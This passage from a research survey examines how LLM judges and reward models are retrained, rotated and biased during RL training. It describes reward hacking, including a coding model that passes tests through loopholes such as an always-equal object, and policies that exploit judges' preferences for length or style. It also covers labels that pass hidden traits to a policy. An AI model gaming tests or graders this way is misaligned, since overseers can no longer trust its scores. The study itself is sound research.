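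The labels were worse than this success suggests. *J-Zero* asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers in each training pair. Claude preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9% of the time at the first iteration, falling to about 66% as the tasks got harder. It preferred the decomposed answer only 21.1% of the time at first, because the solver was still too weak to do the subtasks reliably and splitting a task up usually made the answer worse. Its preference for decomposed answers passed 50% at the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of its first labels agreed with Claude, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

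According to *J-Zero*, the two versions separate after the third iteration because the solver has reached the frozen judge's ceiling. But the decomposed-answer labels also became mostly correct at that time, so the retrained judge may have pulled ahead partly because its training data had improved. The frozen version's plateau is expected if its judge has a ceiling, but the timing of the separation doesn't show that the ceiling caused it.

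A second result fits the argument less well. With a frozen judge of 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, the solver scored 19.58 on unverifiable tasks, more than 3 points higher than with the larger frozen judge. If the ceiling depended only on the judge's capability, the larger judge should have led to the higher score. A particular bias in the larger judge may have held that run back, in which case retraining helped by removing a flaw rather than by raising a general limit. Retraining the smaller judge also improved the solver's score, to 22.33.

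The judge itself improved slightly. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on those rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so the judge does not seem to have learned to reward polished style.

None of this supports letting a policy grade itself. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model built on Llama, so it came from a different model family than the policy, had separate weights and had learned preferences before the loop began. *J-Zero* leaves a judge made from the policy's own base model to future work. When the solver was a Llama model too, the whole procedure added only 1.9 points on verifiable tasks and 0.4 on unverifiable ones. That solver was also smaller and already tuned to follow instructions, so the shared family may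 not explain the small gains.

### Labels that lead back to the judge

A year earlier, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, used a simpler rule for ordering answers. After each policy update, they paired an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy and labelled the new one as better. Their Llama-3-8B policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 47.2% for iterative DPO with the original reward model frozen, even though the frozen version had more prompts for training its policy. They then fixed the retrained judge and used it to train a Mistral policy, which reached 46.8%, compared with 42.0% under the original judge.

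The rule assumes that the policy really has improved. But the new policy was trained to raise the judge's score, so its answers contain more of whatever the judge overrates. In the toy model of bold type, the newer answer would be the bold one in about 59% of first-round pairs where only one is bold, so the rule would train the judge to favor bold type about as much as the 60% it already does.

Shi and colleagues included three safeguards against bad labels. They kept the policy checkpoint that most often beat the previous policy, stopped if that checkpoint won less than 60% of comparisons, and threw out pairs in which the older answer scored much higher. But all three relied on the judge's own scores, so they can't catch errors that the judge makes consistently.

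The solver-over-challenger pairs in *J-Zero* have a milder version of the same weakness. The solver has been trained to score well with the judge and the challenger has not, so if the judge favors bold type, it will appear more often in the winning answers. Decomposed-answer pairs are less exposed because the same solver supplies the material for both answers, which differ in how it did the work. Removing the decomposed-answer pairs also hurt results more in the ablation, although that could equally be because they show the judge better answers.

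Shi and colleagues also tried training the judge only on pairs it had labelled itself. Compared with a mixture of self-labelled and newer-over-older pairs, this lowered the policy's results by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. Using only newer-over-older pairs hurt the policy less, but the judge deteriorated slightly. They suspect that the judge learns little from self-labelled pairs but that these pairs keep it from forgetting what it knew, which would explain why the mixture worked best.

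### Retraining on gold labels

The most direct way to avoid the problem is to collect new labels from whatever the judge is supposed to imitate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a simulation like those of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model standing in for human raters. In each of four iterations, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the better one, and a new judge was trained on those labels. The policy was then trained for 6,000 steps to score higher with the new judge.

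In the first iteration the policy badly overfitted its judge, and its gold score fell sharply below zero once it had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth iteration the gold score stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores had shrunk. Gains levelled off after about three iterations, and every variant tested still showed a little overoptimization after four.

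The method's results depended partly on which labels each judge was trained on and where the policy restarted. Training each judge on the labels from all iterations so far worked best. Part of that advantage came from having more data, but judges trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also clearly outperformed the first judge with no more data than it had, so fresh labels were valuable in themselves. Resetting the policy to its original checkpoint each time was the most reliable option. When the policy instead continued from its previous weights, it overfitted again in the second iteration and never recovered, even with a better judge. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth iteration.

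Wolf and colleagues also explain why the process isn't guaranteed to settle down. Ideally it would end with a judge that stays the same when retrained on the answers of a policy just optimised for that judge's score. By a known theorem, repeated retraining converges to such a judge if, among other conditions, a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a small change in reward can lead to a very different best policy. The evidence for the levelling-off is therefore experimental, and comes from four iterations with very small models (a policy of 410 million parameters and judges of 70 or 160 million).

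### Where new labels need to come from

In all of these studies, at least some of the judge's new labels came from something other than its own verdicts, but the studies differ in how much the judge's scores could still influence those labels.

| Study | Source of the judge's new labels | Influence of the judge's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Answer key | None |
| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | None on the labels |
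| *J-Zero*, decomposed answers | How the solver did the task | Slight |
| *J-Zero*, solver over challenger | Which model had practised answering | Indirect, through the solver's training |
| Shi and colleagues, newer over older | Which policy came later | Indirect, plus filtering by the judge |

A judge's own verdicts can be useful training data when they are mostly right, as they were for Zhu and colleagues' self-judging model. But training on them can't correct the judge's consistent errors. Correcting those requires labels that contain information the verdicts lack.

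Even a model closely related to the policy can learn from outside information of this kind. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic from the same base model as the policy. The critic writes advice on a failed or imperfect attempt at a task such as online shopping, and the policy tries again. A separate reward model scores both attempts, and the critic's reward is

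ln[(1 − score before + η) / (1 − score after + η)],

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring η, advice that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.69, while advice that raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.06. The critic therefore has good reason to keep finding the subtle mistakes of an improving policy. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the average over four benchmarks was 77.9, compared with 70.6 under ordinary GRPO, and Li and colleagues found that a frozen critic's advice became less useful as training went on. The critic can sound as plausible as it likes, but it earns nothing unless the second attempt scores better. The separate reward model is still a possible weak point, since both the policy and the critic train on its scores.

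Other systems freeze the judge's weights and update its instructions. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* did this with a single judge and beat versions that revised the rubric on a fixed schedule. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a system to predict court judgments, keeps its scoring criteria fixed while the policy trains, then revises them between rounds based on the new policy's behaviour. A criterion stays only if it still separates preferred search queries from rejected ones. New criteria need the same outside check as new weights, because a rubric can spread the scores out again by rewarding something irrelevant.

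Revisions can also make a judge worse at things it used to do well, which is why *EvoRS* runs the old and proposed versions on the same answers before adopting a change. In *JET* (2026), which uses a judge to improve the programs that run AI agents, revising the judge cut its error in predicting the true reward by 23% to 25% on partly completed tasks, but made it less accurate on tasks where the agent had failed completely.

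## The case for changing the judge between rounds

A developer can replace a judge that the policy has learned to exploit instead of retraining it. If only the first judge overrates answers in bold type, bold type no longer raises scores once the second judge takes over, and later updates make it rarer. Rotation needs no new labels, and each judge stays frozen while it is in use. But rotation helps only with flaws that the judges don't share.

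### What a policy does when the scoring changes

The closest look at a mid-training switch comes from programming, with test suites in place of judges. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on contest problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its programs passed. The test suite had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. After about 180 steps, 40% of the model's programs passed these tests but failed a complete suite. Beigi and colleagues then copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards.

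One copy switched to the complete suite, which closed all the loopholes. As supporters of rotation would hope, its rate of cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

Three other copies switched to suites that closed two loopholes and left the third open. After 60 more steps, between 49% and 61% of their programs used the remaining loophole. If a new judge shares even one exploitable flaw with the old one, changing judges may therefore just concentrate the exploitation on that flaw.

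The last result is relevant to rotations that reuse a judge. After 80 steps under the complete suite, one copy of the model returned to the original tests, and its cheating rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had stopped using the tricks without forgetting them. When Beigi and colleagues asked it about sample programs during the honest period, it could still explain which wrong ones would pass and why. Repeatedly cycling through three judges would therefore protect less well the second time through than the first, and a judge that is new to the model is more useful than a returning one.

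A new judge can also bring new flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a replacement reward model built to resist the tricks a policy had used to exploit the original. It adds about 15,000 pairs targeting those tricks to the original's roughly 30,000 training examples. A policy trained on the new model's scores still improved at first and then got worse on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support sessions, while its reward kept rising. Most of the tricks it used were new. This was a mild change of judge, because the two reward models shared most of their training data, but it changed which tricks worked without eliminating reward hacking.

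### How often to change the judge

"Rotation" can refer to several schedules, which have quite different effects.

| The judge changes | What one judge scores | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| For each answer | A single answer | Answers to the same prompt get scores on different scales |
| For each prompt group | All the answers to one prompt | Scores within the group are comparable, and each update mixes several judges |
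| For each step | All the prompts in one update | Each update follows one judge |
| For each round | Everything until the next round | The policy has time to adapt to one judge |

Changing the judge for each answer is a mistake under any training rule that compares answers to the same prompt, as DPO and GRPO do. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models judge one another's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10. For answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 8.39 from a Llama judge and 5.99 from a Claude judge. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers, and each of these judges gives two of them its average score. GRPO turns the scores into +1 for each answer the Llama judge scored and −1 for each answer the Claude judge scored. The policy then gets a full-strength update based only on which judge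 scored which answer.

If one judge scores the whole group, its leniency cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in how widely judges spread their scores, which can be large. The Gemini judge's averages for the five models ran from 7.16 to 9.88, while the Qwen judge's ran only from 7.87 to 8.02.

Other parts of a training loop don't have this protection. In the reinforcement learning that Wolf and colleagues used, the policy maximises

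judge's score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy),

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A judge that spreads its scores twice as widely makes the same penalty half as strong. Fixed acceptance thresholds have a similar problem, because 0.8 may be a high mark from one judge and an ordinary one from the next. A graph of average reward will also jump at every change of judge.

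The usual remedy is to put all the judges on a common scale before training. Wang does this for judges that answer Yes or No. The raw signal *G* is the judge's internal score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and the reward is σ(*aG* + *b*). Wang fitted *a* and *b* separately for each judge, using answers from each untrained policy to 1,000 problems, with two answers per problem. Each of Wang's runs kept one judge throughout, but a rotation could use the same step. Because the fit uses answers from before training, a developer who rotates judges should probably refit *a* and *b* on the current policy's answers whenever the judge changes.

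### Random rotation amounts to averaging

The policy still has a fixed target to exploit when the loop picks a judge at random for each prompt group or step.

Let *r*ₖ(*y*) be judge *k*'s score for answer *y*, and let the loop pick judge *k* with probability *w*ₖ, without regard to the answer. The policy's expected reward is then the expected value, over its answers, of

*r̄*(*y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ(*y*).

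Under random rotation, the expected score for a response is the weighted average of the judges' scores. That average stays the same throughout training, whichever judge the loop picks. So on average, random rotation trains the policy against a single frozen judge whose scores equal the panel's weighted average.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made this argument about image generators. Earlier researchers had tried to prevent reward hacking by randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training, a technique called dropout. Even at dropout rates above 95%, the generator still collapsed onto a narrow set of images. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over the random choices gives one new reward function, which a model can exploit like any other. (By reward hacking they mean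 mainly a loss of variety. They prove that maximising any reward without restraint leaves only the top-scoring outputs, which would be true of a perfect reward as well.)

Suppose three judges each give sound answers 0.7. Trick X fools only the first judge, and trick Y fools all three. Averaging their scores can reduce the effect of trick X, but not of trick Y.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
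|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Trick X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Trick Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

A policy trained only on the first judge is rewarded for both tricks, X and Y. When the judges' scores are averaged, X scores well below a sound answer and disappears, but Y still scores highest. Rotating the judges at random gives the same result because the expected reward is the same. How much either method helps depends on what share of the judges' errors are like X rather than Y.

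Long answers may be a real example of a trick that works on judges from different families. In *Judging the Judges*, Y. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under different frozen judges with the same rubrics. Before training, the model's medical answers averaged about 1,600 characters. After training under any of four judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they averaged between about 3,000 and 4,700. Rotating among those four would probably have lengthened the answers too. An explicit length penalty, used with one of the OpenAI judges, kept them to about 1,800 characters without lowering the test score, so the extra length wasn't necessary. A developer who already knows about a trick can do better with a rule against it than with more judges.

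Random rotation and averaging are not quite identical in practice, because GRPO rescales each group's scores. If the first two judges in the example instead gave X 0.75 and the third gave it 0.2, the average would be 0.57, and a policy trained on averaged scores would still drop X. But in a group where half the answers use X and half are sound, GRPO turns any difference between the two halves into +1 and −1, however small it was. X therefore gets +1 under two judges and −1 under the third, and rotation makes it more common. DPO also ignores the size of the difference, since it uses only the order of the two answers. With either method, random rotation works more like a vote than an average, because a judge that objects strongly counts for no more than one that mildly approves.

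Random rotation also adds noise. When the judge changes for each prompt group, an update built from many groups comes close to the panel's combined judgment. Changing the judge at each step biases every update towards one judge, and these biases balance out only over several updates. The main advantage of either schedule is lower cost, because each answer needs one verdict instead of three.

### Why changing the judge between rounds can be different

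The averaging argument depends on each judge scoring answers from roughly the same policy. Rotating judges between rounds breaks that condition, because the second judge scores answers from a policy already trained on the first judge's scores.

Changing the judge between rounds doesn't by itself guarantee a different outcome. Suppose each round finds the best possible trade-off between the judge's score and a penalty of strength β for moving away from that round's starting policy. Each round then multiplies every answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After three rounds with scores *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, the combined multiplier is exp((*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃)/β). The order of the judges therefore doesn't matter, and the final policy is the same as one round of training on their average score would produce with a penalty one-third as strong.

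The shares change as follows with the judges from the table, β = 0.1, and a policy that starts with 90% sound answers and 5% of each trick.

| | Sound | Trick X | Trick Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After judge 1 | 55% | 23% | 23% |
| After judge 2 | 25% | 0.07% | 75% |
| After judge 3 | 4% | under 0.001% | 96% |

In the reverse order, the final row is the same and Y still wins, but X falls to 0.03% in the first round and never recovers. If training stopped after one round, the policy would use X in 23% of its answers or in almost none, depending on which judge came first.

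Unlike in this ideal, the order of the judges matters in real training, because a policy learns only from answers it samples. In the reverse order, X has become rarer than one answer in a million by the time the first judge is used, so that judge would almost certainly never get to reward it. A trick that the policy first samples in the last round can survive because only the last judge scores it, even though earlier judges might have marked it down. The finished model is therefore most likely to exploit the last judge's private weaknesses.

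Later training also overwrites some of what came before. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measures this for DPO runs that trained a model first to be harmless and then to be helpful. The second stage cut the model's average margin in favour of harmless answers from 0.925 to 0.707, a fall of 23.6%. Whichever objective came first, the model still preferred the right answer on it more often than not after the second stage. Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict more than two judges of the same quality usually would, but the result still suggests that the last judge in a rotation has more than an equal share of influence.

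The starting point of each round matters at least as much. Resetting the policy to its original checkpoint, the safest choice when Wolf and colleagues retrained their judge, would defeat the purpose of rotating frozen judges, because the finished policy would have trained only under the last one. Continuing from the previous weights keeps every judge's influence, but also any lasting damage from an early one. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which each round starts from

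(1 − η) × the previous round's starting weights + η × its final weights.

With η = 0.5, half of each earlier round's change carries over, while the last round's change counts in full. This again gives the last judge more influence, so it makes sense to put the most trusted judge last.

### The nearest evidence from training

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled test of rotating judges from different model families between rounds. Liu and colleagues observe that work on training with rubrics usually uses a single judge model and treats it as a fixed detail. Their study compares individual judges with groups of judges that score the same answers together, but does not include a rotating judge. A proper test would compare rotation with each of its judges used alone and with the average of their scores, run the rotation in more than one order, and check the results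 with a judge from a model family not used in training. Without the averaged comparison, an improvement from using several judges could be mistaken for an improvement from changing them between rounds.

The closest training experiment changes the scoring criteria but keeps the same judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, with an average of about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science, and GPT-4o mini decided which ones an answer met. At every step, the method dropped a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. It scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric because they should share a judge.

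Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate test questions to provide a gold score. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's scores for the same test answers kept rising. The table shows each run's highest gold score and its average gold score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

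| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late gold score by up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science but barely changed the peaks. It slowed the decline without preventing it. In science, the run with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The method is more useful to a developer who has no gold label during training and can't tell when to stop than to one who can stop at the peak, who would gain little from it.

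The medical result is also less certain than it looks in the table. Yang and colleagues ran every setting once except 50% dropout on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which they ran twice. The late gold scores for those two runs were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the second run showed no improvement. The 3-point difference between the two runs is larger than the 2-point gain at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and both dropout rates improved the science score at all three model sizes.

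If random changes to the reward only create a new average, it may seem odd that dropout helps at all. Yang and colleagues accept the averaging argument. They show that, before GRPO's rescaling, dropping each criterion with probability *f* multiplies an answer's expected advantage over its group by 1 − *f* and leaves the ranking alone. What changes is the noise, which has variance

*f*(1 − *f*) Σₖ (*w*ₖδₖ)²,

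where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and δₖ is how far the answer's result on it differs from the group average. Take two answers that are each 1 point ahead of their group, and drop half the criteria. If one answer owes its whole lead to a single criterion, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the expected advantage. If the other leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, the standard deviation is about 0.16. A template that satisfies only "well organized" therefore earns an erratic reward, while a broadly better answer earns a steadier one. The paper presents this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, and the sweep of dropout rates fits other explanations too. At 60% the late medical score fell slightly below the score with no dropout, perhaps because so few criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

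The same reasoning should apply to rotating judges. A trick that works on only one judge would get a noisier reward than an answer that all the judges rate highly, so the policy might learn the trick more slowly. A trick that works on every judge would still get a steady reward.

Near-duplicate criteria cause a similar problem in rubrics. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at 8 billion parameters. The equivalent for a rotation would be to treat judges with the same weaknesses as one judge, so that switching between them doesn't count as a change.

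Dropout also did little to reduce the judge's own errors. Late in the medical runs, GPT-4o mini accepted, and the gold judge rejected, 40.4% of all test criteria without dropout and 37.2% with half the criteria dropped. Changing the criteria can't help much when the judge wrongly marks so many of them as met.

### Rotation in evaluation

The case for rotating judges is stronger in evaluation, where no policy is learning to exploit them. *CyclicJudge* considers a developer who wants the average opinion of five judges but doesn't have the budget for five verdicts on every answer. It assigns the judges in a fixed order, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. Over a full cycle, the lenient judges' extra points and the strict judges' deductions cancel out.

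The paper compares the fixed cycle with two other ways to use the same number of verdicts. Picking a judge at random for each answer leaves some imbalance, because a lenient judge may come up too often. Having all five judges score each answer removes the imbalance but covers only a fifth as many answers. With five verdicts per question on MT-Bench, the fixed cycle reduced the variance of a model's score by about 27% to 40% compared with random picks. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 20% of simulated evaluations with the fixed cycle, 27% when all five judges scored each answer, 33% with random picks and 51% with a single judge.

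The lesson for training is limited. If a developer wants a cheap approximation to a panel, assigning judges to prompt groups in a fixed cycle should give each judge a more even share than picking them at random. But the method cancels each judge's overall leniency, which GRPO already removes when one judge scores a whole group. It isn't guaranteed to cancel a judge's bias toward particular kinds of answer, which is what a policy exploits. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

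Developers can also rotate the judge's prompt while keeping the same model. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library for building and training AI agents. Its judge picks a grading prompt at random for each call, so that a policy can't tailor its answers to one wording. Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend the judge mainly for checking finished agents, since calling an outside model for every training attempt would be slow.

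The averaging argument also applies to random prompts used in training, because the policy could learn whatever scores well across all the wordings. The prompt would also need to stay the same within a group. AgentTune can do this by ranking all the attempts at a task in a single call, but when it scores them separately, two attempts may be judged with different prompts. Rewording the question is easy and may well remove a trick that depends on a particular phrase in the prompt, but a preference for long answers or bold type built into the judge's weights is likely to remain.

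## The case for judges from different model families

Replacing a judge may achieve little if the new one learned from much the same data, so developers who want judges with different weaknesses tend to choose them from different model families. Models related to the policy may also judge its work poorly. They may overrate text that resembles their own, including text from a policy that learned to imitate them, and their labels may pass on traits unrelated to the task.

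### Measuring self-preference

A judge that picks its own answers 60% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. Researchers need a separate assessment of the answers' quality to tell which is true.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of their own answers with those of three outside models. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the same instructions, and each then judged the two sets of answers against each other. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, slightly less often than the outside models did (54.5%), so it underrated itself. Llama rated the two sets even, which overrated its own answers by 4.5 points. Small models were far more biased than large ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1, so letting a small policy grade itself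 is risky.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.520, is the paper's measure of bias. It probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the rest may include a fair number in which its answer was better and the person misjudged it.

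Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models on a scale from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if its average scores differed by no more than 0.25. On a sample of difficult cases, this sorting agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time. Each model then judged equal pairs in both orders, and its bias score was

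share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − share where it picks a preselected answer in both orders, when other models wrote both.

Because the preselected answer is arbitrary, the second term is roughly half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It therefore corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order, but not for general preferences, such as one for long answers, which it is meant to remove. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. This hardly matters for training, since the policy gains the same undeserved reward whether the judge recognises its own work or just prefers answers of that kind.

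Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. Self-preference scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores differed even among models from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226, DeepSeek-V3-0324 +0.024 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 −0.097. A developer therefore has to test the particular model that will do the judging for self-preference.

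### The link to probable text

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour their own answers because they overrate any text they find probable. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. Several Llama models showed the same excess preference. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but the probabilities needed for this test aren't available for it, so the explanation is untested on that judge.

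An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the same account. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

In training, the cause of a judge's bias matters more than its size. A bonus given equally to every answer from the judge's family would cancel under DPO and GRPO, but a preference for probable text causes harm because it favours the policy's most typical answers over equally good but unusual ones. In Kim and Choi's experiments, which used a likelihood as the reward, judges made from the policy's own base model gave scores that correlated at 0.98 or higher with the policy's likelihoods. Training on those scores made typical outputs more common and rare ones rarer. A judge that gives verdicts on quality would presumably have a much weaker effect, but in the same direction if Wataoka and colleagues are right.

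### Judging a relative's answers

An answer can be familiar to a judge even if another model wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. Models from four families answered 194 prompts, and one judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge saw its own answers.

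Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its support for other families' answers mixes bias with quality. Write a judge's average support for its own family as 0.5 + *b* + *g*, where *b* reflects how highly the whole panel rates the family's answers and *g* is the extra support from this judge. The comparison then measures 4/3 × (*b* + *g*). Awuni and colleagues instead compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with the other judges' support for the same answers. This cancels *b* and leaves 4/3 × *g*, which they call the lift.

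| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift, in points | Result of the obvious test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same lift, although the obvious test makes the Qwen judge look badly biased and the Yi judge impartial. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, so the Yi judge had to overrate its family's answers to score them about average.

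The average lift was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of quality on a subset of the pairs. The human judges agreed with each other only moderately, however, so this control could have missed small differences in quality. The lifts may also understate the bias, because more than half of the verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, and the analysis counts those as ties. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, although a disproportionate number of those verdicts came from the steadier judges, especially Qwen.

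The audit also supports the link between this preference and probable text. On average, judges gave tokens in related models' answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else, such as shared standards for a good answer, could make related models' text both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

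A smaller study shows that a judge can also disfavour its own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories and had larger models from the same three families compare the results. It measured family preference in essentially the same way, as the win rate a judge gave its own family minus the average win rate the other judges gave that family. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.80 points and the Llama judge by 2.63, but the Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.78.

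Both studies used a Qwen 2.5 judge with 72 billion parameters, so a difference between model versions can't easily explain why the bias changed sign, but the task and the answers were different. Training may have moved the small Qwen model furthest from its usual way of writing, since its feedback scores changed the most, and this may have made its text less familiar to the larger model. Stahl and colleagues describe all three biases as small and give no margins of error. The results at least show that a developer can't infer a judge's bias from its model family.

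### Policies that learned from the judge's relatives

A judge may favour a policy even when the two come from different model families. Developers often fine-tune models on answers written by a stronger model. If the judge is that stronger model or a close relative, it may overrate the policy's answers because they resemble its own. Researchers call this preference leakage, which is also the title of a 2026 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues.

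Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Llama policy on answers written by a Gemma model, and the policy picks up Gemma's phrasing but none of its knowledge. If the lift that Awuni and colleagues measured carried over in full to this policy, a Gemma judge would report a false improvement of about 8 points. Their experiment didn't include such imitators, so whether the lift would carry over is unknown.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues indirectly supports using judges from different model families. When they trained two different models on the same data, both became less biased toward their own answers, which makes them fairer judges when comparing the two. The likely reason is that their answers had become more alike, so each model would favor the other's answers as well as its own. Either one might then overrate both models' answers against those of a third model that had not seen the data.

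Leakage mainly threatens comparisons between different models or between checkpoints from before and after the fine-tuning, so it can make the held-out judge unreliable even when the training judge is sound. SPPO's result on AlpacaEval 2 may be an example. SPPO's reward model was trained partly on GPT-4 data, and a GPT-4 model judges the benchmark, so some of the score could reflect GPT-4's preferences rather than better answers.

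### Traits hidden in preference labels

A related judge can also influence the model being trained in ways unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference for cats only by choosing between lists of numbers.

The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy received prompts asking it to continue a short series of numbers, and wrote five lists for each. The judge's prompt told it that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. The score for each list was

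log-probability under the cat-loving prompt − log-probability under a neutral prompt.

Magistrali and colleagues used the highest-scoring list as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring list as the rejected answer, then trained the policy with DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs. They trained a second copy on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control copy on labels from a neutral judge. They then asked each copy to name its favourite of five animals and measured how much its preference for the target animal changed.

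| Target animal | Judge's labels, compared with control | Reversed labels, compared with control | Difference after one round | Difference after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

For cats and lions, the labels clearly moved the policy towards the judge's favourite animal, although no list mentioned an animal and each label recorded only which of two lists was better. The effect for pandas was negligible.

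According to the paper's summary, such traits strengthen over repeated rounds, which would be worrying for iterative training. But that happened only with a simpler method, in which the policy imitated the chosen lists and ignored the rejected ones. With this method, the difference for lions rose from 2.26 to 3.72. Under DPO, which initially had the larger effect, the differences for all three animals shrank in the second round.

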